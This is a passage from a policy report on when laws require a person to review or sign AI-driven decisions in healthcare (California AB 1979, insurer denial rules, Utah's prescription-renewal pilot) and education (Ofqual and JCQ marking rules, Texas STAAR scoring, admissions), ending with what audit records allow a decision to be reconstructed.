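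Cooley treats such software as no longer a device. Covington's reading is more cautious and closer to the text. It says the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute and has only promised not to enforce it against such software. The FDA could withdraw that promise without any new law. It also hasn't explained how to tell when only one option is appropriate, so the developer makes that judgment first. This matters for review because a doctor who sees one answer can simply click "accept" instead of having to choose from a list.

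### California's AB 1979

States decide who may practise medicine, and California has used that power to regulate how clinicians work with AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Assembly Bill 1979, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), covers health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. These organizations must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. The definition of such a system includes any AI that produces a prediction or recommendation to help with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it clearly covers a deterioration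 score.

The law protects a clinician's ability to judge but doesn't require her to use it. Holland & Knight writes that the provider must exercise independent judgment, but the enacted wording doesn't go that far. The statute sets no minimum level of review and doesn't specify how long she must spend, what she must look at besides the output, or whether she must sign anything or record her reasons. Colorado's definition of human review is much more demanding.

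Earlier drafts of AB 1979 were stricter. One draft, in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), would have banned these organisations from using AI for any activity that requires professional judgment. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), by April 2026 the bill instead required them to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output, and that a professional exercised independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output.

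The California Hospital Association called the duty to "ensure" this "structurally unenforceable". It objected that the duty fell on the hospital rather than the clinician, and that the definitions were broad enough to cover everything from a deterioration score to an automatically drafted discharge summary. Legislators softened the wording, and the association's *Bill Tracker* lists its final position as neutral.

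The association had a point, since no hospital can observe whether a doctor is really thinking. But hospitals do control how many patients she has, what her screen shows and whether she gets into trouble for disagreeing with the software. "Reasonable steps" could cover all of these. The nurse in the invented case was allowed to call a doctor, but her workload and the alerts-only screen arguably gave her little real chance to do so. The statute does not settle whether the ability to exercise judgment includes having time for it.

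Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected workers from retaliation for declining to follow such a system. AB 1979 may therefore have to provide some of that protection. A hospital that disciplines nurses for overriding software can hardly claim to have preserved their independent judgment.

The bans in AB 1979 are firmer, because they don't depend on what is reasonable. The organisations it covers may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves to a licensed person, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. For example, a clinic could not use software to guide an unlicensed assistant through a procedure that only a nurse may carry out. The law allows trainees to use AI in supervised training, and it doesn't cover automated reminders or other messages that involve no professional judgment. AB 1979 doesn't list the functions that need a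 licence, so the reach of both bans depends on other statutes.

Professional licensing boards are mostly responsible for enforcement. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the law, and any health licensing board can seek an injunction if the violation amounts to practising without a licence. The statute sets no specific penalty for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, though other legal remedies remain available. Official summaries of earlier drafts included a warning that the new duties on facilities would widen the scope of a crime. In the summary of the enacted law, that warning applies only to a separate part on medical privacy. Individual doctors therefore face the clearest route to punishment, even though the main duty falls on institutions.

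### Refusal of cover

Before paying for a treatment, a health insurer often checks whether it is medically necessary. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has prohibited health plans from basing that decision solely on AI or an automated algorithm and has required human clinical review. Mondaq's overview lists Arizona, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas among the states with similar laws in force or forthcoming.

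State laws differ in how much human involvement they require. According to the law firm Mintz, Texas prohibits the agents who review claims from using AI to make an adverse determination. *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*, an article by the software vendor Paubox, describes a Washington law under which only a licensed or qualified health professional may make the final adverse decision. That law allows AI to assist if it takes the patient's individual condition into account and undergoes periodic performance review. Utah requires professionals to base determinations on independent medical judgment rather than on AI recommendations.

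The word "solely" weakens a statute that bars refusals based on an algorithm. If a doctor presses a button after the algorithm has finished, the insurer can argue that the refusal no longer rests on the algorithm alone. Utah's wording leaves less room for this argument because it covers the basis of the doctor's decision as well as her involvement. But it is also harder to enforce, since an investigator would need to find out what she considered.

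Litigation over Medicare Advantage plans may clarify how much a doctor's approval counts. In these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, under federal standards. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article critical of the industry, describes one case. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, and his estate is now the lead plaintiff in a suit that began in November 2023.

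The suit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care that person should need. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care regardless of patients' actual condition. The company answers that only medical directors make coverage decisions, following Medicare's criteria, and that the tool helps staff and families plan care (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

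Both accounts could be partly true. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents show that naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a medical director could have signed every refusal even though the algorithm had effectively set the end date. If it applied to averages, longer stays for some patients could have offset shorter ones for others, and the director's decision would have mattered more.

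The suit's best-known figure is the plaintiffs' allegation that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, which social media posts have turned into a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, out of 1,000 refusals, two patients appeal and usually both win, while nobody reviews the other 998 again. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the 90% can't be applied to all refusals. It does suggest that the original review missed things a second reviewer found persuasive.

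The same article reports a similar pattern in broader figures. In 2023, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals, far more than the share alleged in the lawsuit, and won more than 80% of the appeals. Federal investigators who examined refused stays in skilled nursing facilities found that plans reversed 97% of the appealed refusals that naviHealth had processed, only slightly more than the roughly 95% reversed overall.

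In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrides most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue because the court can resolve them by reading the insurance documents. The case is therefore mainly about whether UnitedHealth kept its promises about how it would make decisions, and a verdict may not settle when an insurer can lawfully rely on an algorithm. The ruling also suggests that state laws on coverage refusals may be of limited use to people in Medicare Advantage plans.

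UnitedHealth argued that the plaintiffs never completed the appeals process. According to *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (Skilled Nursing News, 2025), the plaintiffs reply that the company approves any appeal that gets far enough, so nobody ever completes the process. If that is right, patients who persist get their care, but the insurer avoids explaining its method to a court.

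In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how naviHealth built nH Predict and whether it intended the program to replace doctors. The court has not yet certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members, or decided whether the allegations are true.

Cigna faces a separate suit over a system called PxDx. The complaint, as HEALTH CARE un-covered describes it, alleges that Cigna's doctors used the system to refuse claims in batches, at about one claim a second. Cigna is contesting the case. Nobody can read a patient's file in a second, so if the allegation is true, each doctor's approval shows only that she released the batch. The complaint against UnitedHealth concerns pressure more than speed, since a reviewer may have plenty of time to read a file but still be afraid to depart from the prediction. In both situations,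 a signature is useful for identifying someone who can be made to answer for the refusal, but it is poor evidence that she considered the patient.

### Psychotherapy

Therapy is unusual because talking to the patient is itself the treatment. A radiologist can check a program's reading before anyone acts on it, but a therapist who reads a chatbot's conversation the next morning is reviewing treatment the patient has already had.

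According to Mintz's summary, Illinois's August 2025 law, HB 1806, bars AI from interacting directly with patients in therapy. AI may handle administrative work such as appointments, and it may help with client records and notes if a licensed professional oversees it and the patient has consented. Summaries of the law differ on treatment plans. Mintz describes a ban on using AI to develop them, while Mondaq's overview says that AI may not generate them without review and approval by a licensed professional. If Mondaq's reading is right, a therapist may start from an AI draft, which makes the quality of the therapist's review much more important.

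California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903. According to Holland & Knight's summary, it would have required licensed professionals to review and approve diagnoses, treatment plans, triage and other therapeutic decisions that AI produced. It would also have required patients' informed consent before AI recorded or screened them. The bill would have banned direct therapeutic conversation by AI unless the FDA had cleared the product, an exception that the summaries of the Illinois law do not mention.

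Newsom vetoed the bill. He praised its aims but said its definitions and scope were so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools not meant to replace psychotherapy. Deciding where therapy begins is hard, since a program that screens patients for depression before an appointment does something that a therapist also does.

Despite the veto, California still limits clinics' use of AI for therapy. If the law reserves psychotherapy to licensed people, AB 1979 bars the health-care organisations it lists from having AI provide it independently. A company that sells a chatbot directly to the public must follow medical privacy rules under AB 1979, but the duties on independent judgment apply only to the listed organisations.

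### Decisions without case-by-case sign-off

Some systems are useful mainly because no specialist has to look at each case. Software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease could in principle give a result in a clinic that has no eye doctor. Because it analyses a medical image, it fails the FDA's first criterion and remains a device whether or not a specialist checks the picture. But device law doesn't determine who may issue the result, and the relevant section of AB 1979 has no exception for FDA-authorised devices. A Californian clinic would therefore need a clinician to read the photographs unless it was confident that state law doesn't reserve this reading to a licensed person.

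Utah has gone further with repeat prescriptions. State officials can suspend particular legal requirements for a company for a limited time through a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing. The pilot became public in January 2026.

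A patient goes to a website, confirms her identity and answers a chatbot's questions about her health. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy; otherwise it refers her to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the service costs $4 and covers 190 common medicines, but not painkillers, ADHD drugs or injectables. The system is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

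Under the original terms, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which Doctronic's system can renew prescriptions in that class by itself. Clinicians sample and audit those decisions afterwards, according to JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. In July 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal but that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

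Reviewing 250 cases can rule out frequent errors but not rare ones. Even if doctors found no serious mistake in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or roughly one in 80, at the 95% confidence level. That leaves a lot of uncertainty for medicines that thousands of people take every month.

The state has published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports as percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they look like this:

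| What the system did | Requests | What the reviewing doctor thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | Agreed in about 655 cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in about 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | Agreed in about 193 cases and found the system too cautious in about 87 |

The state is right to welcome the excess caution, since an unnecessary referral does far less harm than a dangerous renewal. The 65 cases are more worrying. If the system behaved the same way without review, those prescriptions would go to the pharmacy without the information a doctor had wanted. Many would probably be harmless, but the doctors relied on what the system had gathered, so they could easily have missed a symptom that the chatbot's questions didn't cover.

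The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has set pass marks for another renewal pilot, run by Legion. Doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the pilot passes this stage only if they agree in more than 98% of cases. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the pilot moves to monthly random samples only if they agree in more than 99%. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both marks, but asking for a laboratory result is not quite disagreement, and the state may count such cases differently.

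Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April calling for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. They argued that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. They also complained that nobody had consulted them, and the board's chairman told the Associated Press that they had learned of the pilot from the news. A board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot.

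The Utah Department of Commerce replied to the board's letter a day later, pointing out that doctors were reviewing every recommendation during the first phase (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This answers the concern well for the first phase, but the board was objecting to a programme whose purpose is to end that review. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, similarly warns that human review will become occasional instead of continuous.

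It is unclear who bears the risk once doctors no longer approve each renewal. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's, holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Michelle Mello of Stanford, whose commentary TechTarget reports, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures someone. Insurance can compensate a patient, but a licensing board can't question a chatbot or take away its licence. While a doctor approves each renewal, the board can question that doctor. Once the system acts alone, the people who can explain a bad renewal are those who designed its questions and limits and those who agreed to remove the doctor's approval.

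The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Yet under the agency's own guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients rather than professionals meets the definition of a device. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

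In Utah, an insurer needs a professional's independent judgment to refuse a patient a medicine, but under the pilot's terms a chatbot may eventually renew a prescription without anyone checking it first. This difference is partly justified, because the pilot covers only medicines that a clinician has already chosen, and running out of a blood-pressure drug is also dangerous. But a patient may not notice a wrong renewal until it has made her ill, whereas a wrong refusal gives her a reason to complain.

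| Decision | Jurisdiction | Required person | Timing of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or treatment with software outside device regulation | United States, federal | Device law requires no sign-off, but the software must enable a professional to check the basis of its recommendation | Before she relies on the recommendation |
| Care that AI output informs | California, from January 2027 | A licensed provider who retains the ability to judge independently | No set time or minimum |
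| Clinical function that needs a licence | California, from January 2027 | A licensed person, because AI may not perform it independently | No separate review rule |
| Finding on medical necessity | California | A human clinical reviewer | Before the health plan decides |
| Refusal of approval in advance | Washington | A licensed or qualified health professional | At the final decision |
| Therapeutic decision | Illinois | A licensed professional | Before the decision takes effect |
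| Doctronic renewal, first 250 in each class of medicine | Utah | A physician | Case by case during the first phase |
| Later Doctronic renewal | Utah | Nobody for each case | Samples and audits afterwards |
| Legion renewal | Utah | A physician for the first 1,250 requests | Beforehand for 250, afterwards for 1,000, then monthly samples |

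## When must an educator make or confirm the decision?

A law that requires a person to make a medical decision can name a licensed professional. Education has fewer rules requiring a person to decide, and the strictest concern exams. England does not let AI be the only marker of a student's work in a regulated qualification, while Texas uses software to score most written answers in its state tests. For admissions, placement and dropout flags, the university or school often decides who must review the output.

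### Exam marking in England

In September 2023, Ofqual, England's exams regulator, told all the awarding organisations it oversees that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work breaks its General Conditions of Recognition. Ofqual (2024) explained why in a policy paper. Some 240 organisations, including the exam boards, must follow these conditions, and together they issue about 11 million certificates a year.

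One reason AI is not allowed to be the sole marker is that Ofqual's conditions require a human judgement. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, a notice from one awarding organisation, traces this requirement to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". Software cannot meet that definition however well it marks. The other reason is precaution, since bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the marking unfair. Better software could weaken this second reason, but the requirement for human judgement would remain unless Ofqual changed its conditions.

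Ofqual shows little sign of doing so. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. In a blog post that month, Ofqual (2026) called AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It revised its policy paper in July 2026 and put more emphasis on innovation and growth, but said in its announcement that "our regulatory approach remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

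The ban does not cover all computer-based marking. Ofqual's 2024 paper follows a government definition of AI as adaptive and autonomous, so it excludes systems that can only apply marking rules clearly set by human experts. A program that checks multiple-choice answers against a key would be an obvious example.

It is less clear how much a person must do before the AI stops being the sole marker. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that Ofqual published in January 2026, describes the ban as covering AI as a "sole or primary marker". Williamson also considers how people could be involved if Ofqual ever allowed AI to mark first. They might mark every answer a second time, mark only some of them, or just monitor the statistics. She leaves open which of these would be enough for accountability, and admits that human review is hard to add without losing the time the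 AI was meant to save.

Williamson and Bauckham are both more hopeful about the reverse arrangement, in which people mark and AI checks their marking for unexpected patterns. Every answer then gets a human mark. If the software is wrong, an examiner wastes time on a second look, which is a much smaller harm than a wrong grade.

### Coursework and the teacher's chatbot

In England, teachers mark some of the work that counts towards their students' qualifications. Extended written coursework, for instance, makes up 20% of A-levels in English and history. The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), through which exam boards set common rules for schools, lets each school decide whether its teachers may use AI to help mark this work.

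JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) forbids teachers to leave marking to software alone. An assessor must read every piece of work in full and decide what mark it deserves, whatever the tool suggests, and she remains responsible for that mark. This is a better rule than the state laws that merely forbid insurers to refuse cover "solely" on the basis of an algorithm, because a teacher who approves a mark without reading the work has plainly broken it. Under those state laws, a doctor who approves a refusal without reading it can still argue that she took part in the decision.

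The rule is hard to enforce, though. Suppose a teacher has 30 essays that take 20 minutes each to read. Reading them takes ten hours with or without a chatbot, so the most she can honestly save is the time she would have spent writing comments. She would save far more by skimming, and nobody could tell from the marks that she had. JCQ does not tell her to settle on a mark before she sees the chatbot's. In its section on marking, JCQ asks for clear records when a student's acknowledged use of AI affects the mark, but does not ask for similar records of the teacher's own use.

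Individual awarding organisations can add to this. NCFE, which awards vocational qualifications, requires its centres to train assessors in using AI, make clear who is accountable for final marks, and give guidance on what to do when an assessor and the AI disagree. It concedes that keeping assessors in control may reduce the time AI saves. It also monitors the marks that centres award, which helps to enforce the teacher's responsibility for them.

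JCQ's permission for teachers to use AI in marking became a public controversy in November 2026. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's, a London school, called it preposterous, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. He objected that teachers had not been trained to mark with AI and could use any chatbot they liked, with no evidence that it marks fairly. JCQ answered that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. The news site presents the permission as new, but it was already in JCQ's April 2025 text. Van Reyk's own school bans AI marking, according to *ब्रिटेन में गजब का नियम* (2026), a report on the dispute in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala. Two students taking the same A-level can therefore have their coursework marked under different policies.

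His point about evidence is strong. Williamson compares four kinds of marking software and finds general chatbots the hardest to check. An older engine, trained on human-marked answers to score features its designers chose, gives the same answer the same mark every time, and experts can work out how it reached that mark. A general chatbot may mark the same essay differently on two occasions, and the people who use it for marking don't control its training data. JCQ therefore allows teachers to use the kind of tool they can find out least about, and relies on them to make up for this by reading every word.

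### Written answers in Texas

Texas redesigned its state tests, known as STAAR, in 2023, with six to seven times as many written answers as before. State officials estimated that using only human scorers would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year. In December 2023, the state began using what it calls hybrid scoring. An automated engine scores every answer first, and at least 25% of answers then go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency.

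To build the engine, the agency collected about 3,000 answers from field tests and had people score them twice. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the engine learned the characteristics of these answers so that it could give the scores a person would. People also shape the standard it imitates, because committees study sample answers and write the guidance that human scorers follow.

Two kinds of answer always go to a person. The first are answers to which the engine has assigned a score with low confidence. The second are answers with a "condition code", which marks something unusual. ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, a guide from a regional service centre for Texas schools, lists the reasons for a code:

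- the answer is blank or has too few words
- it mostly repeats itself or copies the test material
- it is in another language
- it seems off topic, or contains ideas the engine does not recognise

The last reason is valuable because an engine trained on typical answers could misjudge a pupil with an original idea. But according to the same guide, all these answers count towards the 25%. If 150 of 1,000 answers are unusual or have low confidence, the agency needs only another 100 to reach its minimum of 250, so people would check about 12% of the other 850. The remaining 750 pupils would get a score that no person had looked at.

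The review therefore mainly checks the system as a whole. Throughout the scoring period, the agency compares the engine's scores with human scores to see whether the engine is drifting. This can show that the engine marks a particular question too harshly, but it does not help a pupil whose unusual but good answer the engine scored too low with high confidence.

The Texas Education Agency considers the arrangement a success. Its own study, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, found that every question met its performance criteria on a random sample of answers. The engine did poorly on the low-confidence answers, which the agency takes as a sign that it is sending the right ones to people. That inference is reasonable, but the result doesn't show how many bad scores the engine gives with high confidence. Williamson warns that agreement with human markers is not enough to show that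 marks are valid, and that the confidence of current AI models may not match their accuracy. Her second warning may apply less to Texas, depending on how its engine works. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises the state and testified for it in court, says the engine is nothing like casually asking ChatGPT for a score.

A pupil or parent who disagrees with a score can ask for a rescore for $50, a fee the state can waive if the score proves wrong, according to downes.ca, a website that relays the Tribune's reporting. Dallas's school district asked for rescores of thousands of tests, and about a third went up, according to the headline of Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Districts have good reason to pick the scores that look most doubtful, so this doesn't show that a third of all scores in Texas are too low. Still, such a large share suggests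 that a rescore is worthwhile for anyone who knows to ask and can risk the fee.

Scoring errors can also affect schools and districts, because STAAR results largely determine the A to F grades the state gives them. The Austin Chronicle reports that the agency has taken over four districts because of low scores. Random errors would mostly cancel out across a district, but a consistent error, such as a low score for a style of writing common among pupils in one area, would not. The agency's monitoring could find such an error only if someone broke the results down in a way that separated out the affected pupils.

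Ofqual would almost certainly reject the Texan arrangement, since the engine is the only marker for most answers. It doesn't follow that English pupils get more accurate marks, because people also disagree about essays, and Williamson notes that answers are harder to mark consistently when students have more freedom in how to respond. She thinks AI marking could be acceptable in the right conditions, provided there is evidence for the particular qualification and its students. Texas has such evidence, though it comes from the agency that saves money by using the engine. England's rule ensures that an examiner has read the answer and can be asked to justify the mark.

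Neither arrangement helps much if an organisation awards grades without an exam. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate Organization cancelled its spring exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to grade 170,000 students in nearly 150 countries from historical data and data on that year's students. Wang (2024), in *Algorithmic decisions in education governance*, reports that many students received lower grades than their teachers had expected and that some lost scholarships. The organisation did not disclose exactly how the algorithm worked, and it offered only its standard appeals or a resit, both for a fee. England also had a dispute over calculated grades that summer. A rule that a person must mark every answer cannot apply when there are no exam answers, so responsibility for such grades lies with whoever approved the formula.

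### Admissions

Universities have long sorted applications before reading them closely. Many American law schools put applicants into presumptive "admit" and "deny" piles, based largely on their credentials. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of AI and Admissions*, a post for the Law School Admission Council, Lowry observes that many AI tools now do something similar after reading the whole application.

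Developers train these tools on records of past admissions, so the tools favour applicants who resemble those admitted before. Lowry argues that if past admissions officers were biased, the model learns their bias. He also worries that nobody can say which features the model picked up. He suggests it might be admitting everyone who uses the word "akin", though he calls this incredibly unlikely.

In a survey Lowry cites, half of admissions offices said they already used AI somewhere in their process. That could mean anything from transcribing interviews to rejecting applicants, so the figure is weak evidence of who makes the decisions. Of the respondents who used AI to make decisions, 90% thought it was somewhat or very likely to reduce bias. Lowry doubts that it does, and these respondents were hardly neutral, since they had already chosen to use it.

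He wants close human supervision but doesn't say what that would involve. Imagine a university with 10,000 applications whose software puts 6,000 in the "deny" pile. Spending one minute on each of these would take staff 100 hours, and a minute is enough to check grades but not to read an essay properly. A dean could sign every rejection and still know almost nothing about most of the applicants. Much like the patient whose deterioration score stayed below the threshold, these applicants would miss out on the careful attention that staff give to others. Reading a random sample of the "deny" pile in full, without showing the reader the AI's verdict, would at least reveal whether the software is discarding good candidates.

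The EU's oversight duty and Colorado's right to request a human review will make up for some of this once they apply, but neither law clearly requires anyone to read an application before the university rejects it. Lowry cites no rule that would require the supervision he recommends.

### Dropout flags and placement

Schools usually treat a dropout score as an aid to staff, so it is easy to leave open who should check it. The hypothetical deputy head signed the form that moved the boy to a lower mathematics track because her school had such a form. The form did not require her to find out why he had missed school.

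Getting Smart's *A Hint is Not a Diploma*, a July 2026 commentary, proposes matching the amount of review to the consequences of an error. Practice questions and hints need little oversight, since a teacher can easily reverse a mistake. Dropout dashboards and placement recommendations are in a middle tier, where teachers should treat an alert as a hypothesis to test. The top tier includes promotion to the next grade, graduation, special education and admissions. Here the commentary calls for strong evidence that the system is valid for the particular decision, and a meaningful human appeal process.

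The scheme is sensible, but the boy's case shows a problem with sorting by type of tool. If his counsellor uses the score of 0.71 as a reason to ring his mother, a mistake leads only to an unnecessary phone call, but when the deputy head uses the same score to move him off the route to engineering, the effect is close to that of a top-tier decision. The commentary's author seems to share this concern and would "fiercely object" if an opaque algorithm tracked a child out of algebra, yet the scheme puts placement recommendations in the middle tier. A school would do better to base the level of review on the action it plans to take with the pupil.

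This is a proposal, and American schools are free to ignore it. Wang describes a system in which more than 13,000 local districts interpret and carry out state policies, and argues that private companies in effect make education policy through their algorithms with little oversight. Wisconsin's dropout system partly fits this description, because the state supplied the scores and let schools decide how to act on them. A counsellor who knows the families may make better use of a score than a state office could, but districts may differ in whether anyone is responsible for checking the flag.

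The Colorado and EU laws might apply to the boy's case, but Ofqual's rule on marking would not help him in England, because it covers regulated qualifications, not a school's own decisions about mathematics sets.

### Remote exams and suspected cheating

Ofqual is slightly less strict about remote invigilation than about marking. In December 2023 it told awarding organisations that using AI as the only remote invigilator was "unlikely to be compliant" with its rules, because human involvement is currently the best way to confirm that the work is the student's own and to detect cheating. It promised to review this position as new evidence appears.

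RM's *The implications of Ofqual's AI policy update for digital assessment* concludes from the July 2026 revision that AI-only invigilation still appears to be incompatible with Ofqual's requirements. RM sells exam software and offers an AI agent that can monitor candidates and intervene, with a process for bringing in a person. How well this protects a student depends on when the person steps in. If the agent interrupts a candidate who has only looked away to think, she loses time and composure before anyone reviews the alert, and a person who clears her afterwards can't restore either.

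English rules rely mostly on people to judge suspected cheating. Teachers who doubt that coursework is a student's own must investigate, and JCQ considers those who regularly work with a student the best placed to judge. Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications* summarises Ofqual's 2026 advice to awarding organisations, which allows statistical and technological tools, including by implication AI-writing detectors, as evidence. Ofqual warns against letting these tools determine the outcome alone, because they can miss cheating and wrongly flag innocent students.

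### Teaching and the reserved acts of medicine

California's AB 1979 can forbid AI to perform a clinical function independently because other statutes already reserve that function for licensed people. Teaching has no general equivalent. A teacher may well need a licence to work in a state school, but the licence does not usually give her sole authority over placements or admissions, so whether anyone has to sign these decisions often depends on the institution's policy.

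The examples mostly support this, with English exam marking as the main exception. Ofqual requires a person to do the marking almost as firmly as medical law requires a doctor to make a diagnosis. But that person need not belong to a licensed profession, and Ofqual's conditions bind the awarding organisation, not the individual examiner. A doctor who approves refusals without reading them may have to answer to a licensing board, while a teacher who copies marks from a chatbot breaks an exam board's rules, and the board or her school would normally deal with it first.

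Texas has no such reservation, and a public agency there removed most of the human scorers through its own scoring procedure. The Texas Tribune reports that the state needed about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle reports a reduction of almost 10,000 from about 15,000. Utah, by contrast, needed a special agreement to suspend legal requirements before it could try something comparable with repeat prescriptions.

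Relying on school policy has some merit, because a school can write a rule that suits its pupils and correct it within a term. But the school can also drop the rule in a busy term, when tired staff are most likely to accept whatever the software suggests. To make sign-off a real check, a school should at least name one person for each decision and state what that person must look at besides the software's flag.

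| Decision | Rule or practice | Responsible person | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in a regulated qualification, England | AI may not be the sole marker | An assessor, who must be a person | Yes, it binds awarding organisations |
| Coursework that a school marks, England | The assessor reviews all the work and sets the mark herself | The teacher or other assessor | Yes, through JCQ's rules for exam centres |
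| Unusual or low-confidence answer, Texas | The engine scores first, then a person | A human scorer | State agency's procedure |
| Any other written answer, Texas | The engine's score stands unless the answer is part of a human check or someone requests a rescore | Nobody for each answer | State agency's procedure |
| University application, European Union | Human oversight of a new high-risk system from December 2027 | Someone competent whom the university assigns | Yes |
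| Adverse decision that a covered tool materially influenced, Colorado | Human review on request from January 2027 | A trained reviewer with authority to override | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| University application where no such law applies | Close supervision, as Lowry recommends | Whoever the university chooses | Only as far as its own policy does |
| Dropout flag or placement where no such law applies | Teachers test the alert, as Getting Smart recommends | Whoever the school chooses | Only as far as its own policy does |
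| Remote invigilation, England | AI alone is unlikely to comply | A human invigilator | Probably, on Ofqual's reading of its conditions |
| Suspected misuse of AI in coursework, England | Staff investigate, and tools supply only evidence | The teacher and school, or the awarding organisation | JCQ's duty to investigate binds; Ofqual's note on tools is advice |

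## Which records allow a decision to be reconstructed?

It is hard to enforce a rule that a doctor must judge for herself, or that a teacher must read every essay, unless somebody can find out afterwards what they did. A nurse who saw dozens of scores in one night won't recall a particular one a year later, so an investigator has to rely on records. These include the audit log, which is a time-stamped record of what the system received and produced and what people then did, and documents about how the deployer chose the system and set it up. The law requires some of these records but leaves much of the detail to hospitals and schools. In the European Union, a deployer may be free to delete its logs after six months.

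### A minimum record

To explain why nobody treated the woman with sepsis before morning, an investigator needs to know which version of the model was running, because a developer can change a model's weights without changing the product's name. The investigator also needs the pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values as the software read them. Laboratories sometimes correct a result the next day, and a score recomputed from the corrected chart may differ from the one the software produced at four in the morning.

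She can learn little from the score of 52 until she knows that the threshold was 60, who approved that threshold and on what evidence. She then has to find out what the nurse could see, what the nurse did and why. The record needs a field for each of these items.

| Question | What to keep | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | A version identifier with every score, and a list of changes between versions | The deployer logs the identifier; the developer keeps the list |
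| On what input? | A frozen copy of the values used, with their times and any gaps | The deployer |
| What did it produce? | Every score, including those that raised no flag | The deployer, or the developer if it hosts the software |
| What was the threshold? | The setting in force, who approved it, when and on what evidence | The deployer; the developer keeps its own recommendation |
| What did the reviewer see? | The screen layout in use and the pages she opened | The developer has the design; the deployer has the settings and access log |
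| When did each step happen? | Times from a single clock | The deployer |
| Who reviewed it, and what did she do? | Her name, role and workload, and whether she accepted, overrode or took no action | The deployer |
| Why? | A short reason in her own words, with the other evidence she used | The reviewer writes it; the deployer keeps it |

If the invented hospital logged only the alerts, since staff respond to those, it would have no record of this patient. If it scores 1,000 patients every hour, keeping every score means 24,000 entries a day, which is not many for a computer. Reasons take much more work to record, because people have to write them. A nurse with twelve patients on a ten-hour shift is responsible for 120 scores and can't write a sentence about each. The hospital should collect the other fields automatically where it can, and ask for a reason only when someone signs a decision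 or overrides the software.

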